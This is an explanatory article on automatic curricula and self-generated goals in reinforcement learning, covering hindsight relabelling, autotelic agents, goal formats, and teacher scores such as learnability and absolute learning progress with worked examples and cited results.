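# Automatic Curricula and Self-Set Goals in Reinforcement Learning

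## What a curriculum is and how a learning agent can set its own

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a task by trying it many times and receiving a numerical reward when it does well. A curriculum is the choice and order of the tasks the program trains on, like a school syllabus. People have usually designed curricula by hand. In an automatic curriculum, an algorithm chooses and orders the tasks using data on the program's performance, and in some systems the program also invents the tasks.

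Quick Chess, a game that introduces children to chess, is an example of a hand-written curriculum. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes how the child first plays with only pawns on a five-by-five board. The second game adds the king and the aim of keeping it alive. Later games add more pieces and use larger boards until the child is playing full chess. A beginner who started with the full game, and learned only at the end that they had lost, would have very little to learn from, and programs trained by reinforcement learning are often in the same position.

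### Agents, policies and rewards

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a board game, a simulated robot arm, or a maze. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action according to its policy, a rule usually implemented as a neural network. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, or rollout, and the sum of its rewards is the return (many systems give later rewards less weight). Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to find actions that earn reward by trial and error and then take them more often.

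Reinforcement learning is hard when the reward is sparse, meaning that the agent gets a signal only on success and success is rare. A robot arm that is rewarded only when a box sits on a target will at first move aimlessly for thousands of episodes and earn the same reward in each. Training then has no basis for reinforcing some actions over others. A task that the agent always solves has the same problem, since every episode again earns the same reward. The agent learns more from tasks that it solves sometimes but not always, and the set of such tasks is called its edge of competence.

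### A corridor with twenty choices

Suppose an agent must pass 20 junctions in a corridor to reach the only reward, at the far end. At each junction it can turn left or right, and the wrong turn ends the episode. An untrained agent turns at random, so it succeeds with probability (1/2)^20, or about once in a million episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, it has about a 1% chance of reaching the reward at least once.

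If the agent starts five choices from the end, random play succeeds once in 32 attempts. Once the agent has learned that stretch, the start moves back another five choices. The agent now faces ten choices but already knows the last five, so it again needs five lucky guesses, which take about 32 attempts. Four such stages cover the corridor in about 4 × 32 = 128 attempts.

The figure of 128 rests on an assumption: one success teaches the agent the whole stretch that it has just walked, and it performs that stretch perfectly from then on. Real agents learn more slowly and slip. Suppose that each learned choice comes out right only 90% of the time. The four stages then take about 32, 54, 92 and 155 attempts, or 333 in all, which is still some 3,000 times fewer than a million. The trainer must also be able to set the agent down in the middle of the corridor, which is easy in a simulator and often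 impossible with a physical machine. (Where an algorithm picks the starting points, the method is known as reverse curriculum generation.)

Under the perfect-learning assumption, the average number of attempts depends heavily on how the trainer picks the start:

| Where each episode starts | Attempts until the agent masters the corridor |
|---|---|
| Always at the beginning | 1,048,576 |
| Moved back in two stages of ten choices | 2,048 |
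| Moved back in four stages of five choices | 128 |
| Moved back one choice at a time | 40 |
| At a random point, with no plan | about 236 |

The last row is an instance of domain randomisation, which means training on randomly drawn levels, where a level is one configuration of an environment. Roboticists use it to prepare a policy for the real world by varying properties such as friction and weight in the simulator. It serves as the baseline for curricula because it varies the levels without judging what the agent should meet next. It works very well in the corridor. One random start in twenty falls right before the reward, so the agent soon learns the last choice and can then learn from starts a little further back. Most of the gain over a million attempts comes from these varied starting points. Careful ordering improves on random starts by a factor of two to six, so comparing the staged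 version only with the top row would greatly overstate the benefit of ordering.

The corridor example favors the random baseline, because every random start lies on the route to the reward. Selecting tasks helps more when a larger share of them are useless. If only one level in a hundred were a point in the corridor and the other ninety-nine taught the agent nothing, random drawing would need about 23,600 attempts, while the four-stage curriculum would still need 128.

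### Hindsight relabelling

Besides moving the start, a curriculum can make success common by changing what counts as success, which requires an agent that can pursue more than one goal. A goal is a task defined by an outcome, such as "the box is at this spot". A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as input alongside the state, so one network can learn to reach many outcomes.

With such a policy, an agent can learn more from a failed attempt. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn only that these movements did not score. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and an agent that takes the net's position as an input can learn from that.

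In this method, the agent receives a goal, attempts it, and stores every step of the episode in memory, together with the goal and the reward. The algorithm then stores the same steps again with a substitute goal, which in the simplest version is the episode's final outcome, and recomputes the reward as though the agent had been pursuing that goal. The agent trains on both sets of records. This is valid because a goal influences the agent's actions but not their physical effects. For example, the same shot sends a puck to the same place whatever the player intended. The method requires a learning algorithm that can use data from behaviour other than the current policy's (an "off-policy" algorithm), and a way to identify, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies.

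Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried this on a puzzle that resembles the corridor. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one bit. The agent must turn a random starting row into a random target row, and it receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches the target. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved the puzzle for rows of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible states. With hindsight relabelling, the same algorithm solved it for 50 bits, or about 10^15 states. They argue that methods that encourage an agent to visit new states do not help much here, because the agent already visits many different states and the space is too big to search.

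They then turned to a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The agent solved none of these tasks without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it, although sliding required choosing substitute goals from outcomes reached later in the same episode. They also tried the usual remedy for sparse reward, which is to give the agent partial credit for bringing the object closer to the target, but the versions they tried failed on every task. In some of those runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push reduced its reward.

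At first, however, the researchers could not train the lifting task without a small hand-designed curriculum of the corridor kind. They recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes there. They later found that a suitable mix of goals, with some target positions on the table and some in the air, could replace this starting state.

Relabelling produces an unplanned ordering of goals. In the corridor, with "reach junction k" as the goal, a random agent gets about one choice right before its first mistake, so the earliest substitute goals lie next to the start. As the agent learns to reach those, and if its network generalises from them to slightly further goals, its failed attempts end deeper in the corridor, and so the substitute goals move deeper too. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

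### Who chooses the tasks

In Quick Chess, a person chose the tasks and their order. Narvekar and colleagues observed in 2020 that people still designed most curricula for reinforcement-learning agents, making a new one for each problem.

A teacher algorithm can choose the agent's tasks. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a function that takes in the agent's training history and returns the next task. Its objective is to maximize the agent's performance on a set of target tasks after a fixed amount of training. The teacher cannot measure that final performance until training ends, so in practice it uses a proxy that it can compute during training, such as learning progress (the recent change in the agent's performance on a task). The teacher can control the starting state of each episode, the goal, the environment, the reward function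 or the opponent.

The chooser can also be a second agent with rewards of its own. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which a task-setter and a policy play against each other, and the task-setter learns to propose goals on the border of what the policy can reach. Self-play in board games is similar, since each opponent is in effect a different task, and an agent that plays against copies of itself meets harder tasks as it improves.

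Finally, the learner can choose its own goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if they generate and pursue their own goals and also produce the learning signal. The paper defines a goal as a compact description that the policy can take as input, together with a function that measures the agent's progress toward the goal, both of which engineers supply in ordinary multi-goal training.

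The distinction between a teacher and a self-directed learner is less sharp than the terms suggest. Colas and colleagues note that moving the goal generator inside the agent can often make an externally driven system autotelic, and the computation need hardly change. It is more informative to ask how much a person still fixed in advance: the space of possible goals, the test of success, or only the learning algorithm.

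### Early history

The oldest of these experiments dates from 1985. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto trained a simulated controller to push a cart left or right so that a pole hinged to it stayed upright. The controller received feedback only when it failed, either because the pole fell or because the cart hit the end of its track. On a two-metre track, it failed more than 250 times before it lasted 10,000 time steps, about 3.3 minutes. When the researchers started with a 4.8-metre track and shortened it to 4, 3 and then 2 metres, the controller failed 82 times in total (64, 4, 9 and 5 times on the successive tracks).

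Selfridge and colleagues also found that a controller that could already balance a light pole needed only 20 more failures to master one ten times as heavy, compared with 86 from scratch. They counted this as a clear gain, but learning to balance the light pole had taken 68 failures, for a total of 88. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish between evaluations that ignore earlier training and those that include it. With earlier training included, the heavy-pole curriculum saved nothing, while the shrinking track still saved two thirds.

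In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) let an agent choose its own experiences. The agent trained a "world model" to predict how the environment would respond to its actions. An earlier design had rewarded the agent for finding situations in which the model was wrong, but random events are always unpredictable, so such an agent would keep seeking them out. The new design instead rewarded expected improvement in the model's predictions. In an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly regular, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than it did with random exploration.

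Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, applied a related idea to a physical robot on a baby's play mat. The robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn, then moved to harder things, and avoided situations in which it could learn nothing. They objected to hand-designed task sequences because a robot that learns all its life would need thousands of them, each with its own reward function, and because people are poor judges of what a machine finds easy, so the "simple" version of a task may be the harder one. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, classified computational accounts of curiosity.

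*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) popularized the name "curriculum learning". The paper studied learning from labelled examples and text rather than from rewards. It defines a curriculum by giving each training example a weight between 0 and 1. The weights may rise but never fall, the mix of examples grows more diverse, and at the end every weight is 1. The corridor does not meet this definition because the trainer abandons the early starting points, but usage in reinforcement learning is looser and covers any rule for ordering experience. In one experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It made the fewest errors when it spent the first half of its training time only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on both sets mixed together from the start did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone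 do not explain the gain.

Bengio and colleagues chose the moment of the switch arbitrarily, but they suggested that a learner might set its own pace by focusing on examples near the limit of its abilities, neither too easy nor too hard.

### The loop

To turn that suggestion into a working system, a designer has to settle six things:

1. Define the goals. What can the agent aim at, and in what form does the policy receive a goal?
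2. Score them. Which goals or levels would teach the agent something at its present level of skill?
3. Generate new ones, since any fixed stock ends up either mastered or out of reach.
4. Practise. The agent attempts the chosen tasks and training updates its policy, with relabelled failures where the method allows them.
5. Check success, by a formula, a program or another model. If the check is faulty, the agent learns to satisfy the check.
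6. Compare the result with a baseline: domain randomisation at the least, and a good hand-designed curriculum where one exists, with all the training on easier tasks added to the bill.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat throughout training because each round of practice changes which tasks are at the edge of the agent's competence.

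## Deciding what counts as a goal

An agent can only pursue goals that its goal format can express, so the designer has to choose the format first. In their survey, Colas and colleagues write a goal as a pair g = (z, R), where z describes the goal and R measures success. For a robot arm that pushes a box, z might be a pair of target coordinates, and R might return 1 when the box is within 5 centimetres of them and 0 otherwise. Tightening the tolerance to 1 centimetre creates a different, harder goal with the same z.

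Two goals in the same environment differ only in their reward functions. If the trainer moves the starting point, redraws the map or changes the friction, the task changes, but the goal may stay the same.

### The loop of an autotelic agent

Suppose the arm starts with the box in the middle of a table. One pass through the loop that Colas and colleagues describe then goes as follows:

1. Sample a goal. The agent observes the starting state, and its goal sampler returns a description, say "box 30 cm to the left".
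2. Act. The policy runs with that description as input, and the agent stores each state, action and next state. The box ends up 10 cm to the right.
3. Relabel. The agent draws a batch of stored steps and attaches goals to them, including some chosen in hindsight, such as "box 10 cm to the right".
4. Reward. The agent computes the reward for each step with its own R. The environment supplies none.
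5. Update the policy on these steps by ordinary reinforcement learning.
6. Update the goal sampler, for example so that it proposes fewer goals that the agent has mastered.

Because the agent computes rewards after the fact, it can apply a revised reward function R to old experience as well as new. The simplest autotelic agents only select goals from a space that an engineer defined. More advanced ones also learn R, the goal descriptions, and which descriptions count as valid goals.

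### Kinds of goal space

| Goal space | Example | How the agent checks success |
|---|---|---|
| Environment parameters | A maze with 12 walls | The environment's usual reward |
| Target states | Box at given coordinates | Distance to the target |
| Learned image encodings | A point in a network's compressed image space | Distance between encodings |
| Sentences | "Slice a yellow potato" | A model reads the episode and judges it |
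| Code | A function that tests whether a toy moved twice | The agent runs the function |

Strictly speaking, environment parameters do not define goals, because they select a level without changing the reward function. With this approach, nobody has to write a new test of success for each level. In a harder maze, for example, the agent still succeeds by reaching the exit. However, the trainer needs control over the environment.

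Target states are the most common choice of goal. Checking whether the agent has reached one is exact and takes little computation, but an engineer must decide which features of the state matter and find a way to measure them. For example, a robot with only a camera isn't given the coordinates of a box in front of it. It could try to match a goal image instead, but pixel difference is a poor measure of how close it is to the goal, because two nearly identical scenes can produce very different images.

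In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) replaced pixels with a learned encoding. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild the image from it. The agent draws random lists as practice goals, and its reward is the negative distance between the current image's encoding and the goal's. A real robot arm trained this way using only camera images pushed a puck to within 4.5 cm of the target on average over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight relabelling on raw pixels.

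A random encoding may stand for a scene the robot cannot produce. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* assumes the agent can reach every state in its images at any time, and *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that this assumption may be false. Its method samples goals to suit the scene in front of the robot. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) calls that a partial fix, because the method does no explicit physical reasoning. The generator also stays close to images the agent has already collected, although methods such as Skew-Fit favour the rarer ones.

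A goal expressed as a sentence can leave out irrelevant details. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) give the example of the colour of the sky. An agent whose goal is to match an exact picture of a garden must also match the sky above it, which it cannot change, whereas the agent can achieve "go to the garden" whatever the sky looks like. An agent can also recombine words to form new goals, so one that can pick up an apple and slice a potato can propose slicing the apple. Teodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that recombination also produces many goals that no agent could achieve.

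Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, tested an agent called LMA3 in a text-based kitchen where each episode lasts 25 actions. A language model listed up to ten things the agent had achieved in each episode, proposed new goals built from two to four old ones, and judged success. LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, but some were synonyms, so the number of distinct behaviours is smaller. A comparison agent had 69 hand-written goals. LMA3 was not given these goals, yet a hand-coded checker found action sequences in its memory for 98% of them. The kitchen was identical in every episode and the agent memorised sequences of actions, so the result is evidence about the range of goals but little evidence of general skill.

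Code that checks whether a goal has been met gives the same result every time, and a person can read it. *LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023) has a language model write either a program that outputs target positions for an existing reward function, or the whole reward function. The second option can express more, but it doesn't reuse the reward function that engineers have already written. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a language model writes goals as reward functions, using estimates of their difficulty and learnability. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of its goals were learnable than with an adaptation of OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system in which language models propose environments. However, code can test only what the environment exposes as data, and some goals, such as "the kitchen is tidy", are far easier to write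 as a sentence than as a function.

### A robot with fifteen objects

In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017) allowed any function that scores a whole episode to serve as a goal, and asked how an agent should divide up a large space of such goals. Their robot had one working arm and two joysticks within reach. The right joystick steered a toy robot, the toy could push a tennis ball, and the ball's movement set off lights and sounds. The robot received 310 numbers measuring 15 objects. It could not influence eight of the objects: six never moved, and two were other toy robots moving at random.

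In the modular design, each object had its own goal space. The robot picked an object and then a random path for that object to follow. In the flat design, a single goal specified all the objects at once, which could demand an impossible combination. Forestier and colleagues divided each object's range of positions into cells and counted the cells that the robot reached. The medians, in percent, were:

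| Object | Random movements | Flat goals | Modular, object picked at random | Modular, object picked by learning progress | Modular, hand-designed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 0.1 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Toy robot | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Flat goals did worse on the joysticks than no goals. Modular goals did better because practice with one object leads to the next. Random movements moved the left joystick 2.9% of the time, practice with the left joystick reached the right one 3.3% of the time, and practice with the right joystick moved the toy 23% of the time. Robots that aimed only at the ball from the start had a median score of zero on the ball.

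The flat and modular designs also differed in how agents varied old movements. A modular agent kept the part before the target object began to move, so it did not lose its grip on a tool while experimenting. Flat agents varied the whole movement. In a simulated version with sticks and toys, Forestier and colleagues also ran modular agents without this protection, and their median coverage of one stick fell from 62% to 13%, close to the flat agents' 11%. Most of the gain there came from protecting the useful part of the movement. But an agent can protect that part only if its goal specifies a particular object, so the protection depended on modular goals.

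The simulation also isolated the effect of uncontrollable objects, which made up 10 of the 15 objects. An agent that picks objects at random makes two thirds of its attempts on things it cannot move. Such agents covered 37% of the stick's range, while agents that favoured objects on which they were improving covered 62%. Without the uncontrollable objects, the two kinds of agent did about equally well.

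### Pre-training on self-imposed goals

Practice on self-set goals might also prepare an agent for tasks that others set later. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) tested this in 13-by-13 grid worlds divided into four or six rooms. Objects in these worlds can turn into other objects under rules that vary between worlds, and the agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch.

The policy in this study receives only rewards, with no description of its goal. It remembers those rewards over a series of episodes in the same world and has to infer what earns them. Pappalardo chose this design because a later task may come with no description, or with one the policy cannot interpret.

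A separate goal-search policy first explores each world for two episodes and proposes every fifteenth state as a candidate goal. It earns reward for finding states that the main policy would struggle to reproduce. A network then predicts the main policy's failure rate on each candidate after several episodes to adapt, and the system draws a goal at random from the candidates with a predicted failure rate between 0.1 and 0.9. Pre-training took 5 billion steps, and the goal search added another 25%.

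On unfamiliar tasks, the pre-trained policy reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as either random behaviour or DIAYN, an older method that trains an agent to develop distinguishable behaviours without reward. As the policy adapted over 30 episodes, its average return rose up to threefold. But on two of the three benchmarks, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

The goal format had a large effect on test performance. By default, a goal specified how many objects of each kind should be on the grid, while the alternative format specified the exact arrangement of the grid and the agent's position. On a separate door-unlocking test, policies trained on object counts averaged a return of 0.75, and those trained on exact arrangements averaged 0.02. In a large empty room, the policies trained on exact arrangements did better, averaging 0.53 against 0.23, but the four training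 runs varied too much to settle that comparison. A likely explanation is that walking around doesn't change the object counts, so an agent trained on them has to practise manipulating objects.

### How a bad choice shows itself

Unreachable goals keep the success rate low however long the agent trains. In a Minecraft experiment, Forestier and colleagues tested whether agents could move a pickaxe to positions drawn from a rectangle around the arena, many of which were out of reach. Even agents with a hand-designed curriculum had a median success rate of only 49%, and their failures included both reachable positions they missed and positions they could never have reached.

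An untrained policy has a high success rate on goals that the agent reaches by doing nothing. On Forestier and colleagues' real robot, the joysticks spring back to the centre. If a goal specified only a joystick's final position, "centred" would always succeed and every other position would always fail, so they used the whole path of the movement. Pappalardo's candidate goals include the starting state, whose object counts the agent can match without touching anything. The lower difficulty limit should remove such goals, but when no candidate falls within the limits, the system draws from all of them. One safeguard that takes little compute is to run an idle policy on a sample of goals and discard those it achieves.

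A reward based on straight-line distance can make the wrong behaviour optimal. Suppose an agent stands at a wall with its target 1 metre away on the other side, and the only door is 10 metres along. The agent can move 1 metre per step, and at each step it loses reward equal to its distance from the target. Over 100 steps, it loses 100 by standing still. Walking through the door takes 21 steps and loses about 111, because the agent must first move away from the target, so the best policy is to stay at the wall. In training, this appears as reward that improves and then levels off while the success rate stays at zero. Colas and colleagues list methods that instead learn a distance based on the number of steps between two states, which would account for the detour correctly.

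A faulty verifier is harder to notice, because the measured success rate looks healthy. For LMA3, Colas and colleagues compared the language model's verdicts with human labels on 100 episodes. It accepted 9% of failures and rejected 9% of successes. If the agent truly succeeds half the time, 9% of the accepted successes are false. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 47% are false, and at 1% the figure is 91%. The verifier is therefore least reliable on the hardest goals, where the agent most needs a correct signal. LMA3 also keeps only the shortest action sequence for each goal, so a short false success can overwrite a longer real one. (The 9% for failures rests on about four episodes, so the true rate could be quite different.)

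### Can a fixed goal space be open-ended?

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended for an observer if it will always eventually produce something else that the observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, so a finite list of goals, such as the 69 in the kitchen, does not meet the definition. Sigaud and colleagues accept, however, that a large enough finite set may look open-ended within an agent's limited lifetime.

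A fixed but infinite goal space can satisfy the definition too easily. An agent that counts to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on satisfies it, as does one that aims for speeds ever closer to its maximum. Sigaud and colleagues suggest excluding such cases by requiring either that the observer demand substantial novelty or that the process keep producing new goal spaces as well as new goals within them. They also acknowledge that their definition does not require the agent to get better at anything.

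Colas and colleagues call LMA3's goal space "virtually unbounded" because language and code seem able to express new kinds of goal indefinitely in one fixed format. But an observer who counts behaviours would not call the kitchen open-ended, because the number of different episodes is finite. The agent has at most about 50 actions available at each of 25 steps, which allows no more than 50^25, or about 3 × 10^42, episodes. Although that is far more than any agent could try, two sentences satisfied by exactly the same episodes describe the same goal, so the number of different goals is also finite.

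In practice, nearly all of the complex goals the language model generated were variations on preparing a meal, because there is little else to do in a kitchen. Colas and colleagues expect the environment to become the main bottleneck as goal generation and learning improve.

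## Scoring tasks by success rate and learning progress

An agent with thousands of possible goals has time to practise only some of them, so its teacher has to estimate which ones are worth practising. Training the agent on each goal and comparing the gains would take more training than it saved, so most teachers score tasks from records of past attempts. The simplest such record is the success rate, p, the share of rollouts on a task that succeed.

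### Three scores

A teacher can accept every task whose success rate p falls within a band, such as 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.9, and draw at random from the accepted tasks. Goal GAN, which generates goals of intermediate difficulty, uses such a band. Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) object in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the thresholds need tuning for each domain and as the learner progresses.

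Learnability replaces the band with a smooth curve:

L = p(1 − p)

The score, p(1 − p) for a success rate p, is 0 for a task that the agent always fails or always solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and highest at 50%, where it is 0.25. It equals the variance of a result that counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent tries a task twice, the chance that exactly one attempt succeeds is 2p(1 − p), or twice the score, so the learning algorithm more often has a good and a bad attempt to compare when the score is high.

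Absolute learning progress measures how much the success rate has changed:

ALP = |p_now − p_earlier|

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* uses the absolute value of the change in success rate, so a falling rate counts as much as a rising one, because a task that the agent is forgetting also needs practice. Tasks also differ in how long they take, so *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) divides progress by processing time. A gain of 0.1 in one minute then scores higher than a gain of 0.2 in five minutes.

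### The expected-improvement argument

An agent gains most from tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. Tzannetos and colleagues derive a formula relating the expected gain to the success rate in two very simple settings.

In one of them, each task is a single choice between two actions, one of which always succeeds and the other always fails. The agent stores a number for each action and picks the action with the larger number more often (a "softmax" rule converts the numbers into probabilities). It learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts the numbers in proportion to the reward. One attempt then goes as follows:

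1. With probability 1 − p, the agent picks the wrong action, receives no reward and learns nothing.
2. With probability p, it picks the right action and receives a reward of 1. REINFORCE raises that action's number by η(1 − p) and lowers the other's by the same amount, where η is the learning rate.
3. The expected movement towards the ideal policy is therefore p × 2η(1 − p), or 2ηp(1 − p).

The expected movement is 0.5η at a success rate of 50% and about 0.02η at 1% or 99%, which is 25 times smaller.

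Now suppose that even the right action succeeds only with probability p*. The expected movement becomes 2ηp(1 − p/p*), which falls to zero when the agent's success rate p reaches p*, the best achievable rate. The resulting curriculum, ProCuRL, picks the task with the highest p(p* − p), where p* − p is the agent's regret.

The other setting is an abstract agent that directly stores its success rate p on each task. A success closes a fraction α of the gap between p and p*, and a failure closes a smaller fraction β. The expected gain is (p* − p)(αp + β(1 − p)), which reduces to ProCuRL's score when α is 1 and β is 0. If p* is 1, that score is highest at a success rate of one half, but only because the agent learns nothing from failures. The best success rate drops to one third if β is a quarter of α, and to zero if β is half of α, so the best task is then one the agent always fails.

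Both derivations also assume that practice on one task has no effect on any other, which rules out the stepping stones that make a curriculum useful. For more realistic policy-gradient algorithms, *LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) shows that the improvement from a small update has an upper bound that rises with p(1 − p), although one common way of normalising rewards removes this dependence. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same expression as a lower bound on the distance between the initial policy and the best one.

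In practice p* is unknown, so Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 for every task, which reduces their score to p(1 − p). They then draw tasks with probability proportional to exp(βp(1 − p)), where β now controls how strongly the teacher favours high scores. At β = 20, a task with a 50% success rate is 148 times as likely to be drawn as one the agent never solves.

They tested two ways of estimating p. One runs extra rollouts on every task, and the other uses the critic, a network that many reinforcement-learning algorithms already train to predict the agent's return. The table gives the mean reward, out of 1, after a million training steps in two environments. The agent steers a point through a gate in the first and rearranges markers on a small grid in the second.

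| How the teacher picked tasks | Gate: reward | Gate: total steps | Grid: reward | Grid: total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p), from extra rollouts | 0.84 | 17.4 million | 0.76 | 34.2 million |
| p(1 − p), from the critic | 0.71 | 1 million | 0.71 | 1 million |
| At random | 0.36 | 1 million | 0.64 | 1 million |
| Favouring high success rates | 0.50 | 17.1 million | 0.11 | 22.6 million |
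| Favouring low success rates | 0.01 | 37.0 million | 0.01 | 35.2 million |

The total includes steps spent on scoring, which made up 94% of the steps in the best gate result. With the total capped at 2 million steps, the rollout version's reward in the gate environment fell to 0.60, below that of the critic version. The critic version clearly beat random selection in the gate environment, but their confidence intervals overlapped on the grid.

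### Five tasks and a coin toss

Suppose a teacher measures the agent's success rate on five tasks at two points in training. In task E, the agent has to predict the result of a fair coin toss.

| Task | Earlier p | Current p | In the band 0.1 to 0.9? | p(1 − p) | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.99 | No | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.248 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
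| D | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.240 | 0.20 |
| E (coin toss) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.250 | 0 |

Task E, the coin toss, has the highest learnability, although the agent can learn nothing from it. A teacher that draws tasks in proportion to learnability spends about a third of the training on E. If it draws them in proportion to absolute progress, B gets 54% of the training, D gets 43%, A gets 2% and E gets none.

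The original ProCuRL formula would have correctly given E a score of zero, because the best achievable success rate on a coin toss is 0.5, and 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The error comes from setting p* to 1. Tzannetos and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can mislead the teacher, for example when no task has an achievable rate above 0.5. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) applies a variance score only to deterministic tasks, in which the same actions always have the same result, and leaves random environments to future work. In a deterministic task, mixed results mean the agent sometimes finds a good sequence of actions and could learn to repeat it.

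Random starting conditions can limit an agent's success rate. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, give the example of collecting jungle planks in Minecraft, which is possible only if the agent starts in a jungle. If it starts there 20% of the time, even a perfect policy has a success rate of 20%. The task then stays inside the success band, with a learnability of 0.16, even after the agent has mastered it.

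Task D shows why a teacher should use the absolute value of the change in success rate. A teacher that counted only improvements would give D no priority while the agent kept forgetting it. With absolute progress, the agent practices D while it still succeeds more than half the time.

None of the three scores shows whether C is impossible or only too hard for now. Teachers usually handle this by choosing a share of the training tasks, often 20%, at random from the whole set. If the agent starts to succeed at C, C's score rises and the teacher can choose it more often.

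Another error arises when a model predicts p from a description of the task. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes that a prediction near one half can result from a mixture of very easy and very hard questions. For example, if half of a set of similar-looking questions have a success rate of 0.98 and the other half 0.02, a model that cannot tell them apart predicts 0.5 for all of them. This gives each question a learnability of 0.25, but the true value is 0.02. *Goldilocks RL* trains its model to predict the variability of the results directly.

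### What a progress estimate costs

The table uses exact success rates, but a teacher has to estimate them from a limited number of rollouts. With n rollouts, the standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.11 for 20 rollouts and p near 0.5. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √(0.11² + 0.11²), or about 0.16. Task B's true gain of 0.25 is only about 1.6 times that standard error.

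Taking the absolute value also turns noise into apparent progress. With 20 rollouts at each of the two times, the coin toss would show average progress of about 0.13, more than half of D's true change. This noise is greatest for tasks with p = 0.5, so with few rollouts, absolute progress partly shares learnability's bias toward such tasks, even if the agent isn't improving on them. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 200 rollouts per task at each time, or 200,000 rollouts per measurement for 1,000 tasks.

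The teacher can also wait longer between measurements, so that there is more change to detect. Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the expected squared error of the estimated rate of progress:

error² ≈ 2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

Here σ² is the variance of a single result, Δt is the time between the two measurements, and μ″ is the curvature of the true success rate over time. The first term is sampling noise, which a longer interval reduces. The second is the error from treating a curve as a straight line. It grows with the interval because older data reflect the agent's current rate of learning less accurately. The best interval shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as many rollouts.

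### ALP-GMM: progress without repeated tasks

A success rate requires repeated attempts at the same task. If a level is defined by continuous numbers, such as the height and spacing of its obstacles, the agent may never meet the same level twice. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) handles this by comparing each level with the most similar earlier one.

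Their students were simulated walkers that had to cross a track studded with stumps. The teacher chose the average height of the stumps and the distance between them, and the simulator then generated a track. Their algorithm, ALP-GMM, works as follows:

1. Generate 250 tracks at random and record the student's return on each.
2. For each new track, search the whole history for the earlier track with the closest height and spacing. The absolute difference between the two returns is the new track's learning progress. If the student scores 150 where it scored 40 on a similar track before, the progress is 110.
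3. Take the latest 250 tracks and fit a Gaussian mixture model to their settings and progress values. Such a model describes a cloud of points as several overlapping clusters, each with a centre and a spread. The algorithm tries between 2 and 10 clusters and selects a number with Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters.
4. Choose the next 250 tracks. For 20% of them, draw the settings at random from the whole range. For the rest, pick a cluster with probability proportional to its average progress and draw the settings from it.
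5. Run the student on these tracks and record its returns, then repeat from step 2 until training ends.

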